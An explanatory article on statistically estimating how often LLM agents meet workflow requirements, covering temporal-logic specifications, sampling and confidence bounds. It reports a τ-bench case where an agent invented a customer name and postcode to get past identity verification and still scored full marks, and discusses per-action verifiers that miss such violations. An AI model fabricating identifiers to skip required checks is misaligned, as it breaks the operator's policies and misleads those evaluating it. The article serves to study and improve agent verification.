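# Statistical model checking of AI agents: estimating from many runs how often an agent meets a workflow requirement

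## What does statistical model checking measure?

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system with random behaviour meets a stated requirement. An analyst writes the requirement in a precise form, runs the system many times, checks whether each run meets it, and uses the counts to compute a bound on the underlying probability. The bound has a confidence level, which limits how often the procedure gives a wrong bound. Computer scientists developed the technique in the early 2000s for queues, randomised protocols and similar systems. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, list later uses in hardware, biology and cybersecurity. Its application to agents built on large language models is more recent.

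### Agents, runs and the refund example

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An LLM agent connects an LLM to tools. Software turns the model's output into actions, such as querying a database or making a payment, and adds the results to the model's input text. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one task, from the first step until the agent stops or reaches a step limit. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in a run.

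Two runs on the same task can differ. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and one different token early on may lead to a different tool call. An operator can remove this randomness by making the software always pick the most likely token, but the tools and users still vary. A payment service may time out, a search may return different results than it did yesterday, and users may phrase the same complaint differently. The task is also random, since nobody knows in advance which customer will write next.

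Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that is allowed to issue refunds. The shop sets three rules: the agent must verify the customer's identity before any refund, tell the customer about every refund it makes, and close the case within 40 steps. Together, these rules form a property, written φ, which is a requirement that is either true or false of a trace. This property is workflow-level because no single step determines whether it holds. For example, the action "refund 30 euros" looks the same in the log whether or not the agent verified the customer's identity first.

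A checker, which may be a program, a person or another model, marks the trace of each run as pass or fail. Each run is then a Bernoulli trial, like one toss of a coin that may be biased. The chance of a pass is the satisfaction probability p, and the chance of a failure is f = 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the number of passes among n runs follows the binomial distribution. The calculation uses only the pass or fail marks, so other differences in the agent's behaviour, such as its wording or any extra steps it took, don't affect the result.

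### A Markov chain with three states

The field's mathematics developed around the discrete-time Markov chain, which has a set of states, an initial state, and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

A very crude chain for the refund agent has three states: the case is open, the agent has closed it in order, or the agent has broken a rule. The probabilities below are for one step and are invented.

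| Current state | Next: open | Next: closed in order | Next: rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Closed in order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without a step limit, the probability x of ending in "closed in order" is 0.8. From the open state, the case closes properly in the next step with probability 0.08, or stays open with probability 0.90 and faces the same odds again, so x = 0.08 + 0.90x. The 40-step limit lowers the probability slightly, because the case is still open after step 40 in about 1.5 per cent of runs, and these count as failures. For this chain, p is therefore 0.08 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9³⁹), or about 0.788.

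The limit of 40 steps also ensures that every run stops and gets a verdict. *Statistical Verification of Probabilistic Properties with Unbounded Until* (Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, 2011) describes a small chain that reaches its goal with probability 1/6 and otherwise runs forever. Without a limit, an analyst who waits for each run to finish would wait forever in five runs out of six.

### Computing p or sampling it

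Solving the equation for x is a small example of exact probabilistic model checking. The analyst supplies an explicit model, with all states and transition probabilities, and a program solves one linear equation per state. The answer has no sampling error, but for large models it is not strictly exact. The tools approach the solution by repeated approximation and, as Younes and colleagues point out, stop according to rules of thumb that carry no formal guarantee.

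The exact method becomes impractical when there are too many states. The three-state chain wrongly treats all open cases alike, even though an agent that has checked the customer's identity is in a different position from one that has not. The model needs a separate open state for each combination of facts that matter, such as whether the agent has checked the customer's identity and whether there is a refund the customer has not heard about. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so thirty of them can produce 2³⁰ states, about a billion.

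Younes and colleagues modelled a server that attends to a ring of stations in turn. With 16 stations, the model had about a billion states, and PRISM, the leading exact tool, ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes. PRISM was much faster than sampling on small models, but its running time climbed steeply with the number of states. One of their two sampling methods showed no noticeable growth in memory use as the number of states grew.

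That figure is not a fixed limit, though. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) ran PRISM on the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which neighbours at a round table compete for shared forks. PRISM handled 25 philosophers, or about 10²⁴ states, in about 41 minutes, but ran out of memory at 30. It could handle that many because the philosophers all follow the same protocol, and a regular model can be stored compactly. The paper's sampling tool took 35 seconds for three philosophers, compared with less than half a second for PRISM, but it handled 100 philosophers in about two hours and twenty minutes, keeping only one path in memory at a time.

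Conversations have no such regularity. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten tokens, and a hundredfold increase in memory would make room for fewer than seven extra yes-or-no facts. The harder obstacle is that nobody has the model to be checked. The shop may reach the LLM only through a paid interface. Even if it had full access to the LLM's token probabilities, it would have no table of probabilities for what a customer will write after a refusal, or for when the payment service will fail.

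Statistical model checking needs no such table. As Younes and Simmons write in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, "we only require that sample execution paths for the systems can be generated". For the three-state chain, this would mean using the table's probabilities to simulate a thousand runs and counting about 788 passes. For the refund agent, it means running the agent, usually against simulated customers and a dummy payment system. The number of runs needed depends on how precise and confident the answer has to be, not on the number of states.

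Statistical model checking gives only a probabilistic answer with a margin of error, and halving that margin takes about four times as many runs. Younes (2005) notes that numerical methods are highly accurate but rest on strong assumptions about the system, whereas statistical methods require only that the system can be simulated. For an LLM agent, there is little alternative to statistical methods.

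### Where the method comes from

Monte Carlo simulation, which goes back to the 1940s, estimates a probability by repeated random trials. Statistical model checking later combined it with the formal languages of verification, so that users can state precisely which property they are counting and set a limit on the error beforehand. *Statistical model checking*, a survey by Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019), dates the field to 2002, when Younes and Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University published a procedure for testing whether p reaches a given threshold. The procedure keeps drawing runs until there is enough evidence to decide.

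Hérault and colleagues instead estimated the value of p, using a number of runs that the user can calculate before starting. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) introduced the name. It deals with a system that is already deployed, which the analyst can observe but cannot restart at will, so the analysis has to use existing traces. The algorithm returns a measure of how strong the evidence in those traces is, and may return "don't know". A year later, the same three researchers extended the method to properties without a time limit in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*.

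A developer with a test environment can run an agent another thousand times overnight. An auditor who receives last month's logs has to work with the runs already recorded, which is the situation Sen and colleagues described.

### From a requirement to a bound

For the refund agent the whole procedure has four steps.

1. Specify. The analyst writes φ in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, and fixes the task distribution, meaning the probability distribution from which tasks and their environments come.
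2. Sample. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 tasks from that distribution and runs the agent once on each, recording the traces.
3. Check. The checker goes through every trace and marks it as a pass or a fail. Suppose 940 pass.
4. Infer. A statistical method turns "940 out of 1,000" into a statement about p. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Budde and colleagues recommend, gives an interval from 0.923 to 0.954 at a confidence level of 95 per cent.

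Only the last step involves statistics, and its result depends on the other three being done correctly. If φ leaves out a rule that the shop cares about, or the checker misses refunds that the agent never mentioned to the customer, the calculation still produces an estimate, with no sign of the error.

One can ask two questions about p. *Statistical Model Checking*, a short introduction from the French research laboratory Verimag, calls them quantitative (what is the probability that the system satisfies φ?) and qualitative (is that probability above or below a given threshold θ?). A developer comparing two versions of the refund agent would ask the quantitative question, while a manager who has decided that the agent may go live at θ = 0.90 would ask the qualitative one.

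The interval can also answer the manager's question. The whole interval, from 0.923 to 0.954, lies above 0.90, so the answer is yes. Had the threshold been 0.95, it would have fallen inside the interval, and 1,000 runs would not have been enough to decide. Tests designed only for the threshold question can often stop much sooner when p is far from θ, but when p is close to θ they need many more runs. Telling 0.949 from 0.950, for example, takes an enormous number. Younes and Simmons therefore let the user choose an indifference region, a band from θ − δ to θ + δ within which either answer is acceptable.

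### What the confidence level says

The 95 per cent in "95 per cent confidence" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If a great many teams each drew their own 1,000 tasks, ran the same agent and computed an interval in the same way, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain p. No team could tell from its own interval whether that interval contained p. The 95 per cent is not the probability that p lies between 0.923 and 0.954, because p is fixed, though unknown, and either lies in that interval or does not.

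Budde and colleagues call a method "sound" only if its intervals reach the stated coverage for every value of p, and they found that many existing tools use methods that do not. The interval formula in most introductory textbooks is one such method. Suppose p is 0.98 and a team makes 50 runs. With a probability of about 36 per cent, no run fails, and the textbook formula then returns an interval of zero width at exactly 1, which misses p. The true coverage is therefore at most about 64 per cent, regardless of the stated level. A method that reaches 95 per cent coverage only on average over all values of p may fall short for the particular agent being tested.

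Specialists misread the error limits too. Younes and Simmons first define them correctly, as the probability of a wrong verdict given whether the agent actually meets the threshold. A page later they reverse the condition, describing the same limits as the probability that the agent is bad given that the test passed it (in their terms, that a hypothesis is false given that the test accepted it). These are different quantities. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of its agent, of which 10 meet the threshold and 90 fall clearly short. If the test errs 5 per cent of the time in either direction, it passes on average 9.5 of the good versions and 4.5 of the bad ones. Almost a third of the versions that passed are bad, even though the test kept to its stated error rate. To calculate the probability that a version is good from the verdict, one also has to know or assume what share of versions were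 good before testing.

The statement "The agent satisfies φ in at least 95 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence" contains two unrelated percentages that are easy to confuse. The first is a claim about how often the agent satisfies φ, which more runs cannot raise. The analyst chooses the second, the confidence level, and could have chosen 99 per cent and accepted a wider interval.

### Whose probability is p?

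The value of p depends on both the agent and the task distribution. Suppose the refund agent satisfies φ in 99 per cent of runs on plain returns and in 60 per cent of runs on disputed charges. If nine tasks in ten are plain returns and the rest are disputes, p is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951. If half of the tasks are disputes, p falls to 0.795 for the same agent.

Very different agents can also have the same p. If p is 0.8, the agent may succeed four times in five on every task, or it may always succeed on four-fifths of the tasks and always fail on the rest. A customer who retries after a failure will probably succeed in the first case but will keep failing in the second. Running a single task a thousand times would not distinguish these cases, because it measures p only for that task.

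"The agent" means a particular version of the LLM together with its instructions, tools, token-sampling settings and step limit. If any of these changes, there is a new p to estimate, and the old runs are evidence about it only to the extent that someone can argue the change doesn't matter. Readers can't tell what a result measures from the model's name and the percentage alone, because they also need to know the tasks and the settings.

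## How is a requirement on a whole workflow written down and checked?

The shop's three rules for its refund agent leave open whether a run passes if the agent verified nobody and refunded nothing, and whether one message sent after two refunds counts as telling the customer about both. An analyst who writes the rules in a temporal logic has to settle such questions before the first run, because every formula is either true or false of any given trace.

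### Formulas over a run that ends

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to describe sequences of states that never end. An agent's run ends, so *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines the safety of an agent's plan in LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi published this version of LTL for finite traces in 2013. In the notation of *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), a trace is a sequence of states π₀, π₁, …, πₙ₋₁, and each state is the set of atomic propositions (basic yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent makes a refund") that are true at that point. Formulas combine these propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and temporal operators.

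| Formula | True in state i if |
|---|---|
| X a (next) | state i + 1 exists and a is true in it |
| F a (eventually) | a is true in state i or in some later state |
| G a (always) | a is true in state i and in every later state |
| a U b (until) | b is true in some state j, at i or later, and a is true in every state from i up to but not including j |
| a W b (weak until) | a U b is true, or a is true in every state from i to the end of the trace |

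A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true in state 0. The conditions for next and until follow *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023), and the one for weak until follows *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021).

The until formula ¬refund U verify requires the refund agent to verify the customer at some point, even if the customer only wanted to know the opening hours. A run without any refund passes if the formula uses weak until instead (¬refund W verify).

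X a is false in the last state of a run, whatever a is, because that state has no successor. *LeanLTL* (2025) calls this "strong next" and distinguishes it from "weak next", which is true in the last state. If the shop wants the agent to tell the customer in the next step after a refund, a run that stops right after the refund fails under strong next but passes under weak next. Notation also varies between papers. In *Formal Explanations*, X is strong next, whereas in *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), a plain X is weak next and X[!] is strong next. A formula copied from one tool into another can therefore give different verdicts on some runs, with no error message.

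A formula written for infinite traces can also change meaning on a finite trace. For example, G F a requires a to be true infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that a be true in the last state.

A deadline is written with a step bound. F≤k a is true in state i if a is true in at least one of the states from i to i + k, and U≤k limits until in the same way. LTL with such bounds is called bounded LTL. The bounds are only shorthand, since F≤2 a means a ∨ X(a ∨ X a), but a bound of k guarantees that k steps are enough to decide whether the formula is true.

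The analyst also has to decide what counts as a step. In the experiment in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025), time advanced whenever an agent was about to call a tool, so "next" meant the next tool call, and messages to the user did not count. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Verifier Tax* that one airline agent called its LLM an average of 11.6 times per run, and 24.6 times after they added a planner and a verifier. Both versions had a limit of 15 conversational turns. A deadline of 20 steps would be generous or tight for that agent, depending on whether a step is a turn or an LLM call.

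### The refund requirement, checked on two traces

Let verify, refund, tell and close be propositions that are true in a state if the agent has just done the thing in question. State 0 is the arrival of the customer's message, so the agent's fortieth step leads to state 40. The shop's requirement is then

φ = (¬refund W verify) ∧ G(refund → F tell) ∧ F≤40 close.

The three parts express the shop's rules on verification, notification and the deadline, in that order. Some dialects of LTLf, including the one in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023), also have operators that refer to the past. With "once" (O), which is true if something holds now or held earlier, the verification rule becomes G(refund → O verify). This is equivalent to the weak until version and closer to how a manager would state the rule.

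| State | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | message arrives | message arrives |
| 1 | verify | verify |
| 2 | refund | refund |
| 3 | tell | tell |
| 4 | close | refund |
| 5 | – | close |

Run 1 satisfies all three parts of φ. Run 2 meets the deadline and contains no refund before the verification, but it breaks the notification rule. A checker can detect the violation by working backwards from the last state, since F tell is true in a state if tell is true there or if F tell is true in the next state. In run 2, F tell is false in states 5 and 4 and true in states 3 to 0. The agent makes refunds in states 2 and 4. The formula refund → F tell is true in state 2, because a message still follows, but false in state 4. This one failure makes G(refund → F tell) false, so φ is false too.

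### The probability operator

The formula φ describes a single trace, but the manager's condition for going live is about how often the agent's runs satisfy φ. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses such conditions with a probability operator. The formula P≥0.90(φ) is true of a starting state if runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least 0.90.

Strict PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P, so the conjunction in φ requires a richer logic. This restriction affects users of PRISM, the model checker from the previous section, because according to its manual, its sampling mode does not support LTL-style path properties. The restriction does not affect teams that check recorded traces with their own program.

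The shop could also set a separate threshold for each rule, but this would be a weaker demand. If each of the three rules holds in 95 per cent of runs, the failures may fall in different runs, so the probability that a run satisfies all three could be as low as 0.85.

### When every step complies and the run does not

Every action the agent took in run 2 above also occurs in run 1, so a monitor that looked at one action at a time would have no reason to reject any of them. Even a temporal formula can miss a violation if its propositions carry too little information, as two further cases show.

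Suppose the shop forbids refunds totaling more than 500 dollars in one case, and the agent refunds 300 dollars three times. A monitor that compares each refund with the limit accepts all three, although the total passes 500 dollars at the second refund and ends at 900. The proposition "this refund exceeds 500 dollars" is false in every state, so combining it with temporal operators can't reveal the violation. The trace must also include a variable, total, that starts at 0 and grows by the amount of each refund. The requirement is then G(total ≤ 500).

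*LeanLTL* describes an extension, LTLfMT, in which formulas about data replace propositions and "next" can apply to a quantity. In LTLfMT, the analyst can write that the next total equals the current total plus the next refund, using weak next so that the last state does not count as a violation. A simpler way is to have the logging software keep the sum and record one proposition, "total above 500 dollars". The formula then stays propositional, but the result of checking it is reliable only if the logging software is.

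Suppose the agent verifies customer A and then refunds customer B. This trace satisfies ¬refund W verify (no refund before a verification), because the propositions verify and refund don't record which customer is involved. The rule has to require that both events concern the same customer: for every customer x, ¬refund(x) W verify(x). For a fixed list of customers, propositional logic can express this with one copy of the rule per customer, but a shop with 100,000 customers would need 100,000 copies. In practice, a checker stores the identity from each verification and compares it with the account that receives the refund.

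Sah and colleagues found a variant of this in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with an airline and a shop, each with written policies. A customer declined to give personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent called the look-up tool with an invented name and postcode, "John Doe, 12345", the tool accepted them, and the agent completed the task. τ-bench gave the run full marks because it compares only the final state of the database with the correct one. A proposition meaning "the look-up succeeded" would also have been true in this run. Catching the violation requires checking where the identifier came from, so Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result from the same session.

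Their main experiment measured how much it helps to check individual actions. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One version of the agent acted directly. In the other two, the same LLM also served as a verifier that examined each proposed action and could send it back for revision. In one of these, the verifier's instructions included the policy rules. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. A script searched the traces for violations, and the researchers counted a run as a safe success if it reached the goal without any.

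For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier blocked 94.1 per cent of non-compliant proposals. Yet the version with the policy rules completed only 0.6 per cent of all retail tasks safely, and 21.5 per cent in total. Across all models and versions, the share of tasks completed safely ranged from 0 to 5.3 per cent. Dantas and colleagues list among their survey's main findings that fewer than 5 per cent of tasks were both safe and correct in most settings, even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked.

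The figures support a narrower conclusion than that sentence suggests. Without any verifier, safe success was between 0 and 2.6 per cent, so blocking did not cause the poor results and may have helped a little. The agents were also weak. They completed between 4.9 and 28.7 per cent of tasks, safely or not, and safe success could not exceed that. The 94 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the violations that the script found. In retail, the script found an invented or otherwise ungrounded identifier in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's runs, while the verifier with the policy rules flagged something in at most 157 of 345. The 94 per cent therefore probably covers only the kinds of violation that the verifier could detect. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier applied its rules turn by turn and kept no record of safety across the run, which it would need to trace an identifier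 to its source.

Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has replicated the study, and they give seven of their survey's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty. They also describe Agent-C, a system with a better result. Its rules cover sequences of actions, and it steers the LLM to a compliant action while the LLM is still generating the tool call. With GPT-5, the share of compliant behaviour rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task performance rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The two studies used different models, tasks and rules, so it is unclear how much of Agent-C's better result comes from checking sequences.

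### Runs that stop before the verdict

A trace may cover only part of a run because the test budget ran out, a server crashed, or the log is incomplete. Sometimes the recorded part is enough to decide the verdict. If the agent must verify before making a refund, no later step can repair a refund made too early. But if the agent must tell the customer about a refund and hasn't yet done so, the verdict depends on the rest of the run. LTLf treats the recorded trace as complete and returns "false", which is correct if the agent stopped there. If only the recording stopped, the agent might have told the customer later.

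Suppose 930 of 1,000 runs pass, 50 fail, and 20 break off undecided. The pass rate for this sample is between 93 per cent, if the undecided runs all count as failures, and 95 per cent, if they all count as passes. Dropping them, as many analysts would, gives 930 out of 980, or 94.9 per cent. This assumes that the undecided runs would have passed as often as the others, even though long and troubled runs are the most likely to hit a budget. PRISM avoids this assumption by reporting an error if any path is still undecided after 10,000 steps, its default limit.

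A step limit that also applies in deployment is different because it is part of the agent. Its value can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. In Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, GLM-4-9B without a verifier had completed 14.7 per cent of tasks after 10 turns and 28.7 per cent after 30.

An until formula with no limit may never be decided. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2017) reviews attempts to deal with this. Hérault and colleagues suggested trying longer and longer simulations but gave no rule for when to stop. In 2005 Sen, Viswanathan and Agha proposed stopping a run once it reached a state from which the goal could not be reached. They tested for this by running further simulations from that state, each with a small "termination probability" of ending at every step to keep it finite. Younes and Simmons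 later showed that the method works only for Markov chains without loops. With a termination probability of 1 per cent per step, for example, only about 37 per cent of simulations last 100 steps, so a goal many steps away seems less likely to be reached than it is.

Daca and colleagues check each run, while it is in progress, for a set of states that it keeps revisiting. If such a set has no exit and does not contain the goal, the run will never reach the goal and the simulation can stop. The set may, however, have an exit that the run has missed by chance. Suppose the analyst knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the run has moved on from each state in the set 500 times and always stayed within the set, the chance that it has missed an exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The method requires no knowledge of the chain's transitions beyond this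 minimum probability.

LLM agents fit these conditions badly. An agent's state includes the conversation so far, which grows with every step, so the same state hardly ever recurs. The smallest transition probability may also be tiny. If it were one in a million, 99 per cent confidence would take about 4.6 million visits to each state. A step limit avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to runs of limited length.

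### Probabilities inside probabilities

PCTL allows one probability operator inside another. The shop might require that, with probability at least 0.95, the agent never enters a state from which it has more than a 10 per cent chance of leaving the customer uninformed. The inner probability depends on all the ways a run could continue from a state, but a trace through that state shows only one of them. To estimate it, the analyst has to restart the agent from that state many times.

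As Daca and colleagues note, Younes and Simmons assumed that simulations can start from any state. In a test environment, a developer can arrange this by saving the conversation and the database and resuming from the copy. An auditor who has only logs cannot do this, and neither can anyone testing with real customers. With 1,000 runs of 40 steps each and 100 restarts per state, the nested condition also takes 4 million additional partial runs. Any errors in the inner estimates carry over into the count of outer passes. Most requirements on agents do not need nesting, and a single operator around a property of the whole trace takes far fewer runs to test.

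### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The formula G(refund → F tell) is vacuously true of every run without a refund. An agent that refused all refunds and closed every case within 40 steps would therefore satisfy φ with probability 1.

This can distort a result even when the agent refuses nothing. In the earlier example, 940 of 1,000 runs passed. Suppose that in 800 of them the customer only had a question, so the agent made no refund and the run passed. All 60 failures are then among the other 200 runs, so the agent followed the rules in only 70 per cent of the runs where it made a refund. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is about 0.63 to 0.76. The shop probably cares more about this share than about the overall pass rate of 94 per cent.

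Analysts can guard against vacuous passes by reporting how often a rule's condition arose, or by adding the task's goal to the formula. Safe success in the τ-bench study takes the second approach, counting a run only if it reached the goal and broke no rule.

### How much of the intent reaches the formula?

A well-formed formula can still mean something other than what the shop intended. Many teams will want an LLM to translate their rules into formulas, and Dantas and colleagues consider this step the field's bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language described the same task as the original text.

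The numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which asked LLMs to translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or painting floor tiles, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that a planning program could search for a solution. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were readable by the software and 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but only 24.8 per cent described the right one. The 34.2 per cent is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on the task. Both models date from 2024, and PDDL problems describe a starting situation and a goal, not rules about the order of events. Some of the errors were also matters of convention. The models kept adding object types that the given version of the task did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues disregarded them.

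Newer work also finds that translations can be acceptable in form but wrong in meaning, though how often this happens varies greatly. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let gpt-4.1-mini revise its translations up to twice. On tasks from Planetarium, 26.7 per cent of the final translations were semantically correct without a worked example and 41.7 per cent with one. On comparable tasks from another benchmark, 84.2 per cent were correct without an example. In additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, many translations again passed the automatic checks, while the share that matched the reference varied more.

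Temporal formulas are closer to what the shop needs. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines two formulas as equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both, which software can test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7 per cent of its specialised system's output was well-formed but only 27.8 per cent was equivalent to the reference. For three general models from 2024, between 7.1 and 15.4 per cent was equivalent. In *LTLGuard* (2026), symbolic tools raised the score of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 7.1 to 40.0 per cent.

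Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) are more optimistic in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, concluding that general models have become useful assistants for this work. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement, whereas an equivalence test against a single reference accepts only one. This difference in grading and the use of newer models may partly explain why their conclusion is more favorable than the low percentages reported elsewhere would suggest.

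A shop that needs a translation has no reference formula to compare it with. Asking another LLM to judge the translation is not a safe substitute. Rosa and colleagues compared an LLM critic's judgements with their own on 24 translations, and the two agreed on 13. The shop can do better by testing the formula on short traces whose correct verdict it already knows. Suppose a translator had written F refund → F tell for the notification rule, which means that if there is a refund at some point, there is a message at some point. Run 2 satisfies this formula although the agent never mentioned the second refund, so that one trace exposes the mistake. The checker's own misjudgements are a separate source of error, covered in a later section.

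Without such tests, a wrong formula can produce what Dantas and colleagues call false assurance, a clean verdict on unsafe behaviour.

A formula can be useful without capturing the whole intent. *An Approach to Checking Correctness* argues that a complete description of correct behaviour often specifies too much, and that it can be better to fix a few sequences and leave the rest open. In its example, a weather service made up of three agents, one rule requires that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call is the greeting and the one after that returns control to the weather agent. Ten runs with a large model broke none of the rules, while ten with a small model in two of the agents produced occasional violations. These results correctly describe the order of calls, although the rules do not check whether the forecast was accurate.

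If the formula leaves out some of the shop's rules but gets the others right, every run that meets the shop's full intent also satisfies the formula. A 6 per cent failure rate on the formula then means that at least 6 per cent of runs violate the intent, so the agent does what the shop wants in at most 94 per cent of runs. If the formula is stricter than the intent, for instance because it requires a message in the very next step when the shop would accept one a few steps later, some runs that fail the formula are acceptable to the shop, and the share of runs that violate the intent may be below 6 per cent.

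## How many runs does an estimate need?

Once the shop can mark each trace as a pass or a fail, it has to choose n, the number of runs. The observed pass rate p̂ is the number of passes k divided by n. More runs usually bring p̂ closer to p, but every run takes time and money. The formulas below assume that the analyst fixes n before the first run and that the runs are independent. Tests that stop early and runs that influence one another need other methods.

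### The Okamoto bound

In 1959 Okamoto proved a limit on how far a pass rate can stray from the true probability. For every p, every n and every ε above 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the pass rate is too high by ε or more. The same limit applies to a pass rate that is too low by ε or more, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For a confidence level of 1 − α, this must be no larger than α. Solving 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ α for n gives the condition that Budde and colleagues state:

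n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Many authors call this the Hoeffding or Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963.

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(2/α) is about 3.689. A half-width of 0.05 then requires 738 runs, and a half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445.

Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, because the formula divides by ε². The square arises because the standard deviation of the pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which halves only when n quadruples. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs, because α appears only inside a logarithm. With ε at 0.05, going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence raises the number of runs from 738 to 1,060, and 99.9 per cent takes 1,521. Each further tenfold reduction in α adds about 460 runs.

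The formula does not contain p, so an analyst can use it without knowing anything about the agent. But n must then be large enough for the least favourable p, and the formula gives a larger n than even that p requires. Suppose a team is willing to accept a 5 per cent probability that its pass rate is off by more than 0.01, and therefore makes 18,445 runs. If p is 0.5, the actual probability is about 0.7 per cent. If p is 0.95, it is about one in a billion.

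### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method calculates an interval for p directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose 190 of 200 runs pass. The analyst rules out values of p that would make this result too surprising. If p were 0.85, for instance, 190 or more passes would almost never occur, so 0.85 is ruled out. The lower limit, p_L, is the value of p at which the probability of 190 or more passes is α/2. The upper limit, p_U, is the value at which the probability of 190 or fewer passes is α/2.

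To find these limits, the analyst uses the Beta distributions, a family of probability distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Imagine that a computer draws n random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counts each number up to p as a pass. There are at least k passes exactly when the k-th smallest number is no larger than p, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1). The limits are therefore quantiles of Beta distributions. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives them as

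p_L = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1) and p_U = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a draw from Beta(a, b) falls with probability q. If no run passes, p_L is 0, and if every run passes, p_U is 1. Most statistical software can compute the interval.

The interval lies entirely above p only if the number of passes is so high that the probability of getting at least that many, given p, is below α/2. Likewise, it lies entirely below p only if the probability of getting that many passes or fewer is below α/2. The probability that the interval misses p is therefore at most α, whatever p is.

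If an agent passes 190 of 200 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval goes from 0.910 to 0.976. Okamoto's half-width for 200 runs is √(3.689/400), or about 0.096, so that interval goes from 0.854 to 1.046, which is cut off at 1. Even after the cut, the Okamoto interval is more than twice as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval. A manager whose threshold is θ = 0.90 could approve the agent using the Clopper–Pearson interval but could not decide using the Okamoto interval.

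If the manager cares only about how low p could be, the analyst can put all of α on that side by replacing α/2 with α in the formula for p_L. This raises the lower bound from 0.910 to about 0.917 at the same confidence level.

### Planning the number of runs

The width of a Clopper–Pearson interval depends on the result, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, proved that the interval is widest when half of the runs pass. The analyst can therefore choose the smallest n that makes even that interval narrow enough. For ε = 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, Budde and colleagues found that 9,701 runs are enough, about half as many as the Okamoto bound requires.

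An agent that is nearly ready for use should pass far more than half of its runs, and then fewer runs will do. According to Thulin, the expected width of the Clopper–Pearson interval is approximately

2z√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n,

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The analyst puts in a guess for p, sets the expression equal to 2ε and solves for n. In Thulin's example, a guess of 0.05 and a width of 0.05 give 331 runs, and an exact calculation gives 329. By symmetry, a guess of 0.95 gives the same number.

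| Half-width ε | Okamoto, any p | Clopper–Pearson, worst case | Clopper–Pearson, if p is about 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | about 400 | about 90 |
| 0.025 | 2,952 | about 1,580 | about 330 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 9,701 | about 1,920 |

The last column gives the number of runs for an average width, so a particular interval may be somewhat wider or narrower. A wrong guess at p also changes the width, but the confidence level will still be at least 95 per cent. If the shop plans for 0.95 and makes 329 runs, but p is really 0.90, the interval will be about 0.068 wide instead of 0.05.

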